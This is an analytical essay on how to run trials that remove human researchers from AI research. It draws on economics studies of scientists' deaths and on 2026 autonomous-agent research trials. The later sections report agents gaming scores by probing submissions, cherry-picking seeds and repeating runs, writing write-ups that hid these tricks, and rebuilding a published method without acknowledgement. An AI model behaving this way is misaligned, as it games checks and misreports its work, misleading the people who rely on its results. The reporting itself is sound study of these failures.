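A research group can run sound experiments on a badly chosen question for a long time. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which draws on interviews with five AI researchers, describes a mistake in which someone realises that a question was misguided only after seeing the experiment's results. Discovering the mistake takes at least as long as the experiment, and could take months for a large project.

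Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent for about ten weeks as it ran roughly 100 experiments on a new design for an image classifier. Its first 13 experiments raised accuracy on a standard test from 70% to 94%, but the next 29 raised it only to 95%. If the experiments were evenly spaced, the first 13 took about nine days. Accuracy reached nearly 97% after people gave the agent access to research papers, allowed it to change more of the code and asked for new mechanisms. They made these changes together, so it isn't clear which helped. People also spent one or two hours a day watching for breakdowns, and an agent without that help might have stopped sooner. But no human group worked on the same problem for comparison, and people might have got stuck too.

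The agent was slow to abandon approaches that had stopped working. Near the end it found one small improvement and then tried five variations on it, all of which failed. Its notes included an instruction to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but it then proposed another variation. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* had a similar tendency to commit too quickly to unpromising approaches, although the researchers had told them to spend a minimum amount of time exploring.

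On a single problem, such plateaus can appear within days. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to eight copies of one agent. The copies' best scores ranged from 68 to 100, and the gaps persisted after they had used much more compute. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) attributes plateaus like these to agents becoming more conservative as their sessions get longer. Adding more agents may not help much if they all run on the same model. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours training a small language model and matched the version released by its developer, but they settled on one recipe early and tested few alternatives. If nobody stops such projects and gives their compute to better ones, more compute is wasted as more projects reach a plateau.

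Weak standards of evidence do damage when later work depends on a false result. In the ten-week study, the agent found that training on blends of images reduced accuracy on a small dataset, so it stopped using the technique. The technique helped on a harder dataset with a larger model, but the agent rechecked the setting only after people told it to tune its training methods again. A company may wait months between large training runs, and a mistake like this could go unnoticed until the next one.

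Agents sometimes catch such problems themselves. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He et al., 2026) describes an Amazon system that spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model without human intervention. Scores on the system's internal test reached record highs, while the model's score in a public competition hardly moved. The agents noticed the mismatch and changed what they were searching for. The model reached 0.86 in the competition, compared with 0.87 for the top human entry. But people had built and checked the starting code, and without the competition's outside score, the agents might have kept optimizing for the internal test.

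Researchers have measured how long neglected code takes to cause problems. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Code complexity rose by 41% and stayed high, which slowed later work. Developers were present throughout and used tools from 2024 and 2025, so two months is only a rough guide for current agents working alone. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) also finds that complexity keeps growing after projects adopt coding agents, and that early speed gains are large only in projects that had not used AI tools before.

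Training colleagues probably takes the longest to produce a benefit. In a three-month trial, the hours that senior researchers spend teaching junior ones slow the staffed arm, but most of the benefit comes after the trial ends, so the measured retained share is too high. Economists have tracked losses for years after scientists died or were dismissed, but those scientists worked in human groups.

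The delays in this table are rough estimates, and the one for training has no direct evidence behind it.

| Human contribution | When its absence might begin to show | Reason for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning dead ends | Within days or weeks on one problem | Agents' scores level off this quickly in the studies above |
| Choosing directions | After several weeks or months | Prepared ideas must run out, and the agents' own projects must produce results |
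| Keeping code in order | After about two months | Cursor's adopters had lost their gain in speed by then |
| Standards of evidence | At the next large training run | Mistakes made at small scale can stay hidden until then |
| Training colleagues | After a year or more | New researchers take a long time to become productive |

### A model of the delay

A simple model combines immediate and delayed losses. Let *f* be the share of progress that the unstaffed arm loses as soon as people leave, and *s* the further share that it loses as carry-over runs out. The slowdown after *t* months is then

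*f* + *s*(1 − e^(−*t*/*d*))

Here *d* is a time constant. About 63% of the delayed loss has arrived after *d* months, and 95% after three times as long. If the staffed arm keeps a steady pace, the average slowdown over a trial of *T* months is

*f* + *s*[1 − (*d*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*d*))]

As an invented example, suppose that *f* is 10%, *s* is 40% and *d* is six months.

| Length of trial | Average slowdown over the trial | Slowdown in the last month |
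|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 13% |
| 3 months | 19% | 24% |
| 6 months | 25% | 34% |
| 12 months | 33% | 44% |
| 24 months | 40% | 49% |
| Long run | 50% | 50% |

The six-month average is 24.7% before rounding, so this workflow would just meet Cotra's criterion for full automation. It would clearly fail in a twelve-month trial.

Even if a company knew the formula, it could not predict the long run from a short trial. Suppose instead that *s* is only 10% and *d* is six weeks. The average slowdown in the first month is then 12.7%, almost the same as the 13.2% in the original example, but the long-run slowdown is 20% instead of 50%. Early on, the slowdown grows at a rate of about *s*/*d*, which is the same in both cases. The experimenters have to wait until this growth starts to level off before they can tell a small loss that arrives quickly from a large one that arrives slowly.

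The exponential shape is an assumption, but it has a precedent. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) reports that exponential curves were a reasonably good fit for how users' willingness to click on adverts changed after Google altered which adverts it showed. Research groups might behave differently. If agents inherit a queue of 400 equally good experiments and run ten a day, the slowdown could stay flat for 40 days and then jump.

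The immediate loss could even be negative, because agents often have to wait for people. Kwa sketched a future METR project that would take about 42 days, including eight days for two rounds of internal review. Without the reviews, it would take about 34 days, so the work would go about 24% faster. The harm from any errors the reviewers would have caught would come later, as part of *s*.

### When the slowdown shrinks

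A short trial can also make people look more important than they are. The agents start with a workflow that people designed for themselves, which requires approvals that nobody is there to give and information that staff never wrote down. If the agents can fix these problems, any early slowdown will shrink.

An OpenAI team went through something similar when it built a software product without writing any code by hand. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that early progress was slower than the team expected because the agents lacked the tools and structure they needed. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. They then wrote their principles into the project's files and set agents to find and fix violations regularly. Lopopolo describes human taste as "captured once, then enforced continuously". Those rules would keep helping the agents if the engineers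 left, so they are also a form of carry-over. But it was the engineers who worked out what was missing. Lopopolo also does not know how well the structure of such code will hold up over years.

Small changes to a workflow can recover a lot of lost progress. Cai and colleagues periodically started four new agents from the existing files, without the previous agent's chat history, and continued with whichever did best. Across 13 tasks, this raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.78 out of 1 with the same compute. People designed this method, but agents in an unstaffed arm could try similar changes or read about them in published papers. Agents might also learn to imitate absent colleagues. After METR's exercise, one player, Tom Cunningham, suggested that every report include an agent's best guess at what particular reviewers would say. These guesses would preserve some of the reviewers' standards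 but could become outdated as the research changed.

Adding a temporary loss to the earlier example shows how adaptation affects a trial. The loss starts at 30% of progress and fades with a time constant of one month. The slowdown is then 32% in the first month, 26% in the second and third, and 29% in the fourth. A company that stopped after three months might think the slowdown had levelled off at 26%, when it was still rising towards 50%. The slowdown held steady in the second and third months because the agents were adapting about as fast as the carry-over was running out.

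A one-month trial can just as easily lead to the opposite mistake. If the workflow had the same temporary loss but no delayed loss, its slowdown would be 29% in the first month and 10% in the long run. The trial would reject the workflow even though its long-run slowdown easily meets the 25% criterion.

### Frozen and improving models

Models can improve a lot during a long trial. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compared two Claude models that Anthropic released two and a half months apart. METR estimated that the older model could complete software tasks of about five hours with a 50% success rate, and that the newer one could do the same for tasks of about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Newsroom America reported that the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months on METR's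 original graph. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in a year.

The experimenters can freeze the models, so that both arms use the same versions throughout, to find out whether today's agents could keep research going without people. They can instead give both arms each new model as it arrives, to measure how much progress a company would lose if its people left now and its agents kept improving.

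Trials with updated models and frozen models could give very different answers. Suppose that in the original example, without the temporary loss, new models halve the size of the delayed loss every six months. The slowdown then peaks at about 23% after five or six months and falls to 19% by the end of the year. With frozen models, it reaches 45%. With updated models, the company would meet the 25% criterion throughout the trial, even though the agents it started with could not have met it for long.

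This example may overestimate how quickly new models learn to replace people's slow-acting contributions. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has improved coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but is harder to apply to work whose success takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. Coding could therefore improve much faster than the skills that matter most late in a trial.

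The source of the new models also matters. If both arms receive models from the rest of the company, the unstaffed arm still benefits from human research. A stricter trial would let each arm use only the new models it trains itself. An arm that fell behind would then have weaker agents, which would slow it further. This design is closer to Cotra's thought experiment, because the company in it would have to develop its next model without its staff.

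Freezing the models makes the result easier to interpret, but the result may be out of date when it arrives. If the time constant is six months, it takes 18 months for 95% of the delayed loss to appear. Few companies would want their researchers to use the same models for that long, and by the end they would have little reason to ask whether models that old could replace researchers.

### When to stop

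Experimenters need to estimate how long carry-over will last before planning the trial. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* advises companies to base this estimate on what they already know. A research company could work out how long its queue of experiments would last and look up how long its past projects took to go from an idea to a large-scale test.

The experimenters should leave an initial period out of the long-run estimate, much as Hu and Wager discard data after each switch. In the original example, leaving out the first six months of a twelve-month trial raises the average slowdown from 33% to 41%, which is closer to the eventual 50%. Leaving out those months also removes most of the effect of any temporary disruption. They should still publish the early results, since a company might want to know whether it could manage without its researchers for a few months.

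Analysts should report the slowdown for every month as well as the average. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) warn in *Focus on the Long-Term* that short-term effects do not always predict long-term ones. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe how some effects of software changes fade as the novelty wears off, while others grow as users become more engaged. Monthly figures are noisy, as the calculations of measurement error showed, so analysts should fit a curve to all the months instead of comparing one month with the next.

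The trial should stop only when the slowdown has levelled off, and the experimenters should define what counts as levelling off before anyone leaves, so that they can't stop in whichever month looks best. The trial should continue despite a flat curve if the agents are still working through inherited experiments, or if none of the projects they chose themselves has reached a large-scale test. Even a slow rise can matter. In the original example, the slowdown is growing by only 0.9 percentage points a month after a year, but it will still rise by another 5.4 points. (For an exponential curve, the remaining rise is the current monthly rise multiplied by *d*.) If the company has to stop earlier, it should say that the slowdown was still growing and give the latest monthly figure along with the average.

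A method that Hohnhold and colleagues used to study Google's adverts could separate the effect of a long absence from other changes. They compared users who had seen a new version of the adverts for a long time with users who had only just been switched to it. Both groups saw the same adverts, so any difference came from their earlier experience. In a research trial, the experimenters could copy the staffed arm after six months, remove the people from the copy and run it beside the original unstaffed arm with the same models. In the original example, the new copy would slow by 13% in its first month, while the older arm would be slowed by 36%. A new model or a larger cluster would reach both arms at once, so it would be less likely to hide the effect of the longer absence. The method needs extra compute. The new copy would also start with six more months of human work behind it, so the analysts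 should compare how fast each arm progresses from its own starting point.

The experimenters should keep measuring after people return. Google's researchers did this by showing both groups of users identical adverts after a test and looking for remaining differences. Suppose a research group loses 1.5 months of progress during a six-month trial, a slowdown of 25%. If it then works at 80% of the other group's pace for two months while people repair the agents' mistakes, it loses another 0.4 months. Including that loss raises the slowdown to 32%. A quick recovery would not prove that the agents had done no damage, because people may come back with ideas they had while away. The returning researchers should therefore record how many hours they spend on repairs and which of the agents' results they reject.

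An absence can also lead to lasting improvements. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, by Larcom, Rauch and Willems, examines a London Underground strike that forced many commuters to try new routes. Some kept their new routes after the strike because their old ones had not been the best available. Returning researchers might likewise keep some of the agents' new ways of working, and their group could then progress faster than the group whose researchers never left.

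## What happened when scientists left human research groups

Economists estimate what scientists had been contributing by studying what happened after they died suddenly or governments dismissed them in large numbers. These studies are relevant because no company has published a trial of removing human researchers long enough to show slowly developing losses.

Most of the studies below count only the output of the people who remain. A human-removal experiment compares the output of whole groups, so it also counts the work that the missing people would have done themselves. Suppose one of ten equally productive researchers leaves and the other nine each become 8% less productive. The group's output falls by about 17%, but most of these studies would report a fall of 8%.

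### Deaths of collaborators

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still doing research. They followed these scientists' coauthors at medical schools, an average of 47 per scientist. They matched almost every coauthor with someone of similar career age, past output and history of collaboration who had worked with an eminent scientist who was still alive. They measured output by counting papers, with more weight for those in frequently cited journals.

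Two later studies used a similar design to study inventors. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, combined American tax and patent records to match each inventor who had died at 60 or younger with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They assigned the dead inventor's date of death to the living one as a placebo, then compared the two inventors' collaborators. Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2026), in *Filling the Gap*, did much the same with German employment and patent records.

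| Study | Who died | Average loss among collaborators | How the loss developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | 112 eminent life scientists | 8% of papers, weighted by journal | Grew steadily, became clear after three to four years and showed no recovery |
| Jaravel and colleagues | 4,714 American inventors | 9% of patents, weighted by citations | Grew gradually to 15% after eight years |
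| Poege and colleagues | 845 German inventors | 4% of patents, or 8% weighted by citations | Peaked after about five years |

The German averages are imprecise, and neither differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. In a 2022 version of the paper, which used a shorter period and a different statistical model, Poege and colleagues found a significant loss about a third as large as the American one.

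Unfinished joint projects cannot explain most of the loss among the life scientists. On average, the coauthors had last published with the eminent scientist nine years before the death. Their output still fell by about 5% when Azoulay and colleagues excluded papers written with that scientist.

The placebo group in the American inventor study shows another way a before-and-after comparison can mislead. These inventors' earnings grew more slowly after the made-up date of death, although nobody had died. Ageing may explain some of this, but the selection of the sample probably mattered too, because everyone in it had to have patented something before that date. A company would have a similar problem if it chose a research group for a trial just after an unusually productive period, because the group's progress might slow even if its people stayed.

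### Why the losses took years to appear

Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors could keep using an eminent scientist's last ideas for some time before exhausting them. American medical research grants also typically last three to five years, so the scientist's absence might not have affected coauthors until they next applied for money. Grief is a less likely explanation, since its effect should be greatest early on.

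Jaravel and colleagues point out that a sudden loss of ability can look gradual in patent data. Inventing and patenting something typically takes more than a year, so patents from earlier work keep appearing after a co-inventor dies. To check this, they compared technologies in which patents build on one another quickly with slower ones. The loss was much less gradual in the fast technologies, but it still lasted.

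The delay therefore seems to depend partly on how quickly a field turns work into measurable results. The American inventors' loss reached 15% after eight years. If it had grown in a straight line, it would have been only about half a percent after three months. The average over the whole period understated the eventual loss, as in the decay model for long absences.

### Whose absence mattered most

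The life scientists' coauthors lost most when they had worked on questions similar to those of the scientist who died. The estimates of Azoulay and colleagues imply a loss of about 17% for the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most, and about 6% for the rest. Working at the same institution made no clear difference, and neither did the dead scientist's total grant funding or connections to the panels that award grants. Coauthors of the most cited scientists seemed to lose more than others, but the evidence for this is weaker.

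Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas, but they call their evidence circumstantial. They could not rule out other kinds of influence, such as favours from journal editors. If they are right, removing the people who supply an AI company's research ideas could do more lasting damage than removing those who argue for compute.

Among inventors, the effect also depended on seniority, which Jaravel and colleagues measured roughly by earnings. Inventors in the lowest quarter of earnings lost about $2,700 a year when a co-inventor from the same quarter died, and about $6,600 when the co-inventor was from the top quarter. When the co-inventor who died was from a lower quarter than the survivor, there was no clear loss. These estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that a trial that removed only junior researchers would provide little evidence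 about the effect of removing senior ones.

The studies disagree about whether the loss depends on how closely people had worked together. Inventors lost more after a co-inventor's death if the two had worked together recently or over many years. Their patents without that person fell by only about 3%, so most of the loss was in joint work. Azoulay and colleagues found no clear difference between close and casual coauthors. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that an eminent scientist's ideas might help coauthors regardless of how often they work together.

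Author lists also miss some contributions. Poege and colleagues cite research by Oettl, who used acknowledgements in papers to measure how helpful scientists were, and found that productivity fell after the deaths of eminent scientists known for helping others. In an AI company, the equivalent might be a researcher who spots a flaw in someone else's experiment over lunch. Experimenters who chose whom to withdraw from code contributions or project lists could easily leave that person in place.

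### When an employer fills the gap

The German study's most useful result for trial design is that a co-inventor's death had virtually no effect on the survivor's patents when the two had worked at the same establishment. When they had worked at different establishments, Poege and colleagues found that the survivor produced about 0.08 fewer patents a year, a drop equal to 12% of the average.

The researchers think that employers made up for the loss by hiring, moving staff between projects and keeping good records. They measured record-keeping by how often an organisation's inventors built on its earlier patents without help from the original inventors, and hiring by the share of inventors who had recently joined. After a colleague died, inventors' output fell substantially at organisations that were weak on both measures and rose at those that were strong on both.

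Employers could not fully offset the death of one of the most productive colleagues, which caused a significant loss. The death of one of the least productive was followed by a gain, perhaps because the replacement was better.

In the 2022 version of their paper, Poege and colleagues favoured the explanation that survivors could demand more resources because the employer now depended on them. Further tests gave little support to that idea. The current explanation is more plausible, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to workplaces, and they measured hiring and record-keeping only indirectly.

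Jaravel and colleagues found something similar among coworkers who had never invented anything with the person who died. Their earnings did not fall, and they produced slightly more patents. But Jaravel and colleagues note that inventors could depend heavily on their coworkers and still lose nothing when one dies, if the employer can replace that person.

An unstaffed arm cannot hire replacements, so removing researchers one at a time from a well-run group could hide losses that would appear if everyone left. Good records would still help the agents, so experimenters should match the two arms on the quality of their documentation. Otherwise, the unstaffed group could appear less dependent on people only because its researchers had written more down before they left.

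### Losing many people at once

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) examined much larger losses. The Nazi government dismissed scientists, most of them Jewish, from German universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed university facilities. Waldinger compared the output of science departments that lost different amounts of staff and facilities. This is closer to a human-removal experiment than the studies of deaths, because it measures the output of whole departments and so includes the loss of the dismissed scientists' own work.

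When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. Departments could apparently rebuild laboratories more easily than they could replace scientists. Standard deviations measure how much output varies, so these figures can't be converted into the share of output a department kept without knowing the average.

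That ratio of four to one may not apply to AI research, which depends heavily on compute. Under Greenblatt's rough formula, a 10% cut in labour slows AI progress by 5.6% and a 10% cut in compute slows it by 4.6%. But the formula combines human and AI labour and doesn't cover how research recovers from a cut. A company can buy more processors but may struggle to replace a scientist who knows why earlier projects failed.

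In related work on the dismissals, Waldinger estimated that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a researcher's output by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, according to Jaravel and colleagues. He found no wider effect on other researchers at the same university. A department's total output can therefore fall substantially even if most of those who stay are as productive as before.

Recent wars offer less precise evidence. In *War and Science in Ukraine*, Ganguli and Waldinger (2023) found that Ukrainian scientists were producing about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion. About 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, and 22% of top universities had suffered physical damage. Ganguli and Waldinger think the loss of people was the main cause of the decline. However, the war disrupted people, buildings and international partnerships at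 the same time, so their effects are much harder to separate than in a planned trial.

Breaking up a team can also reduce output even when its members keep working. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Inventors who had relied on teamwork later produced fewer and less influential patents, but those who moved to a new employer together became more productive. A company that withdraws an established team should therefore try to keep it together during the trial. If the company scatters the members across other projects, some of the slowdown after they return could come from the reorganisation.

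### Gains in the wider field

The death of a leading scientist can create an opening for researchers outside that scientist's group. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died. Collaborators of the dead scientists published less in those subfields, as the earlier study would suggest, but researchers who had not collaborated with them published more, by an average of 8.6% according to a working-paper version.

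Their additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many came from people who had not previously worked in the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues found that intellectual, social and resource barriers had discouraged newcomers, who mainly entered subfields that were less hostile to outside ideas. They concluded that leading scientists tend to hold on to their positions "a bit too long".

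A trial confined to one research group would miss such gains. A company might withdraw a senior scientist who has spent years steering compute towards one approach. The group's agents may continue with that approach because most of their plans and notes concern it, while another group takes up the idea the scientist had blocked. The trial would then record a loss even if the company made more progress overall. The company could look for these gains by checking whether other groups start working on questions the scientist had rejected.

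If the other group is the staffed arm, its gain would exaggerate the slowdown, just as leaked ideas would. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang worried about similar links between their two sets of coauthors, so they repeated the analysis without people closely connected through shared coauthors, and the result held up. An unaffected comparison group would be harder to find in a company where everyone knows everyone else.

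### How agents differ from surviving colleagues

The people who remained in all these studies could still choose questions, judge results and train newcomers. They could also find new collaborators, which seems to be how the life scientists' closest coauthors replaced part of their lost joint work. Agents might be worse at those tasks, in which case removing all the people would do more damage than the human studies suggest. But a company can copy its best agent thousands of times, and the copies can read every file the staff left behind. The studies don't show which difference matters more, so an 8% loss among human coauthors can't be used to predict a retained share of 92%.

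The timing may also differ. Agents don't apply for medical grants, and experimenters can record each result on the day it arrives instead of waiting for a journal or patent office. If AI research went through the same process ten times as fast as the American inventors did, the loss those inventors suffered over eight years would happen in about ten months. But some steps, such as large training runs, might not speed up that much.

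Past departures could help a company estimate the delay. The company could compare what happened to departed researchers' projects in fast-moving areas, such as improving a small program, and in areas that depend on large training runs.

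## Trials in which AI agents did research without researchers

During 2026, several groups gave agents a research problem and left them to work on it for days with little or no help. The agents designed the experiments, wrote the code, watched the runs and judged most of the results as they went. These trials removed humans only partially, because people still chose the problem, set the budget and judged the finished work. The agents did best when the problem came with a score that a program could calculate.

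### Training a strong model from weak labels

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of a problem people may face later, when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, a model had to say which of two chatbot replies was better. A model with half a billion parameters labelled the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the aim was to use those labels to train a four-billion-parameter model to do better than the smaller one.

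The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% right, and the strong model would get 80% right if it trained on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 64.6% would recover 23% of that 20-point gap, and one that brings it to 79.4% would recover 97%.

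Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% within five days. Together, the agents worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

Each agent could propose ideas, train models and submit predictions to a remote program that returned the score. The agents also posted their findings to a shared forum and could copy one another's code. They succeeded with many approaches that the authors had expected to fail. One method, which recovered 75% of the gap, checked whether the weak teacher had given the same label to examples that the strong model represented similarly. It then trained only on the half of the examples with the most trustworthy labels.

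People had chosen the problem, built the datasets, defined the score, supplied working code for the existing methods, and given each agent a different rough direction to start from. Wen and colleagues tested the effect of removing this last, small contribution by running another nine agents without assigned directions. Those agents improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

The agents without directions quickly converged on a few kinds of idea. To measure variety, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families and calculated the entropy of the mix. With nine agents, entropy is 0 bits if they all pursue the same family and about 3.2 bits if they all pursue different ones. A list of vague directions takes little time to write, but here it kept the agents' work varied long after people had stopped contributing. Each condition had only one team of agents, though,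 so some of the difference in scores could be luck.

Another human contribution, a fixed workflow of planning, coding, testing and analysis, seemed to do harm. In earlier development runs, agents that had to follow it did worse than agents that could organise their own work. The workflow pushed them into full training runs before they had done small tests of whether an idea was plausible. Wen and colleagues did not check this at full scale, but it may be a case where removing a human role raises output.

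The agents scored about 4.2 times as high as the human researchers, but this is not a retained share of 420%, because a staffed arm would have had the researchers and the agents working together. That arm could hardly have scored much above 97%, since a score of 100% means that the student does as well as it would with correct labels. Comparing the time each arm took to reach, say, 90% would have been more informative. The agents also put in far more hours than the two researchers, about seven times as many if the researchers worked eight hours a day for the whole week.

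### Gaming the score and testing it at scale

Some of the agents' methods raised the score without solving the problem. Agents submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and compared the scores to learn which answer was correct. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of. They also trained models from many random starting points, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.

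On two other datasets, the agents found ways to ignore the weak teacher. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right. In coding, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or worked out which model had written each program and how often that model was correct.

None of the researchers running the trial had predicted these tricks. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. People in this trial therefore also had to notice and repair broken scores.

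The researchers then tested whether two of the agents' methods from the chat task also worked on the mathematics and coding data, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

Wen and colleagues also tested one method at production scale. It had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiments, but when they applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training systems, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they asked the model for its preferences in the wrong way, since they tried only one way of asking. Even so, a company deciding whether its agents could replace researchers would care more about this result than about the 97%.

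### Tuning small language models

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, left a coding agent to tune the training of a small language model. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, its training took 11% less time.

The agent repeatedly chose and made a change to the training program, trained the model for up to five minutes, and kept the change if the model's prediction errors fell. Karpathy had chosen the goal, written the original program and decided how to measure success.

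The trial had no group with human researchers, so the best available comparison is with earlier work on the same project. Karpathy had thought the project was already fairly well tuned by hand. In the week to 5 February, two changes had cut by 9% the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The agent's 11% reduction came later, when the easiest gains had probably been made, but the agent also made far more attempts than a person would in two days.

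Only about one experiment in 35 led to an improvement. That rate is good enough when an experiment takes five minutes. If each had taken a day, running them one at a time would have taken the agent nearly two years.

Prime Intellect ran its autonomous agents on a similar contest, in which people compete to train a language model with 124 million parameters as efficiently as possible. The rules fixed the model and its data. The agents were very good at searching for better settings and combining known methods, and they beat the human baseline. But they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new records set by people to keep improving. Claude Opus repeatedly stopped working. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, never stopped but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

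The agents therefore had no human colleagues but still benefited from human competitors. A company that removed its own researchers but let its agents read everyone else's papers would be in a similar position. If all the people in the contest had stopped at the same time, the agents would probably have run out of improvements sooner.

### Rediscovering a method that people had found

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents try to invent a training method as good as one that people have recently published. In a first trial, described in Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), neither of two leading models came close.

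The human method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). A model training on coding problems by trial and error usually gets a single number for each attempt, such as 0 for a program that fails. That number doesn't show what went wrong, even if the computer has printed a detailed error message. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization lets the model read the message and work out what it should have written, then trains it to write that without seeing the message.

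Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and neither had seen the human paper. People supplied the goal, the score and the starting method, and the agents had to do everything else, from the first idea to the final write-up.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from breaking the rules. After Epoch AI corrected for both, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seemed to come from techniques the model had already learned. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

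The agents' own write-ups were more flattering. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs so that luck would eventually produce a high score, and their transcripts show that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the models' methods at length without making clear that they were old, useless or both.

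Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check every result. Epoch AI's staff did so here, and the 15% figure reflects their corrections. In an arm without human staff, other agents might have accepted the original claims and used them to plan the next experiments.

In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 the missing idea by supplying the text of the human paper. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while the researchers were finishing the study, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also began to rebuild the method but stopped after several disappointing experiments. None of the three agents matched the original result.

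In these extra runs, people had in effect supplied both the question and the answer, and the agents only had to make the answer work. Their failure suggests that human researchers contribute more than ideas. When a good method performs badly at first, somebody has to work out whether the problem is in the method or the code, and Fable 5.1 apparently drew the wrong conclusion.

### Two unpublished papers

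*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* used questions that had no score. In this design, which the paper calls a shadow evaluation, the researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers reviewed the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model has changed. For example, a model trained on loan applications from a boom may start to receive applications from a recession, and its predictions may become unreliable without any visible error.

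The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each could spend $3,000 on calls to the model and had a separate allowance for experiments. Each could also search the web and start subagents (further copies of the model that handle part of a job). For feedback, each had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft, and access to three outside reviewing tools. The human authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject". Twelve collaborators had estimated in advance the chance of a score of at least "weak accept", and their median estimate was 30%.

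The failures began early. The agent working on personas had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours and some basic positive results. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments with artificial data. It spent its remaining time, more than 100 hours, arguing that no such detector could exist. The human author who reviewed that paper called this conclusion a huge leap from a few failed attempts.

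Over about 15 rounds of revision, the AI reviewer never recommended accepting a paper, and it raised many of the same objections the human authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One of the human authors observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The reviews listed serious flaws alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. When the outside tools disagreed, both agents relied too heavily on the most lenient one.

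The agents also managed time and money poorly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its paper complete seven hours before a deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again. The researchers think the agents had little sense of how much they could do in an hour because they had learned about research from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

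The agents also lost track of their instructions over several days, acknowledging the rules on exploration early on but later ignoring them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so a real conference would have rejected them without reading them. The persona paper had no figures in its main text, while the human version had 15.

To check whether these problems were specific to one model, the researchers gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex. It did better in finding a real dataset to work with, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on small tests of different hypotheses. That left almost nothing for testing its chosen method properly or writing the paper, and the result had most of the same faults.

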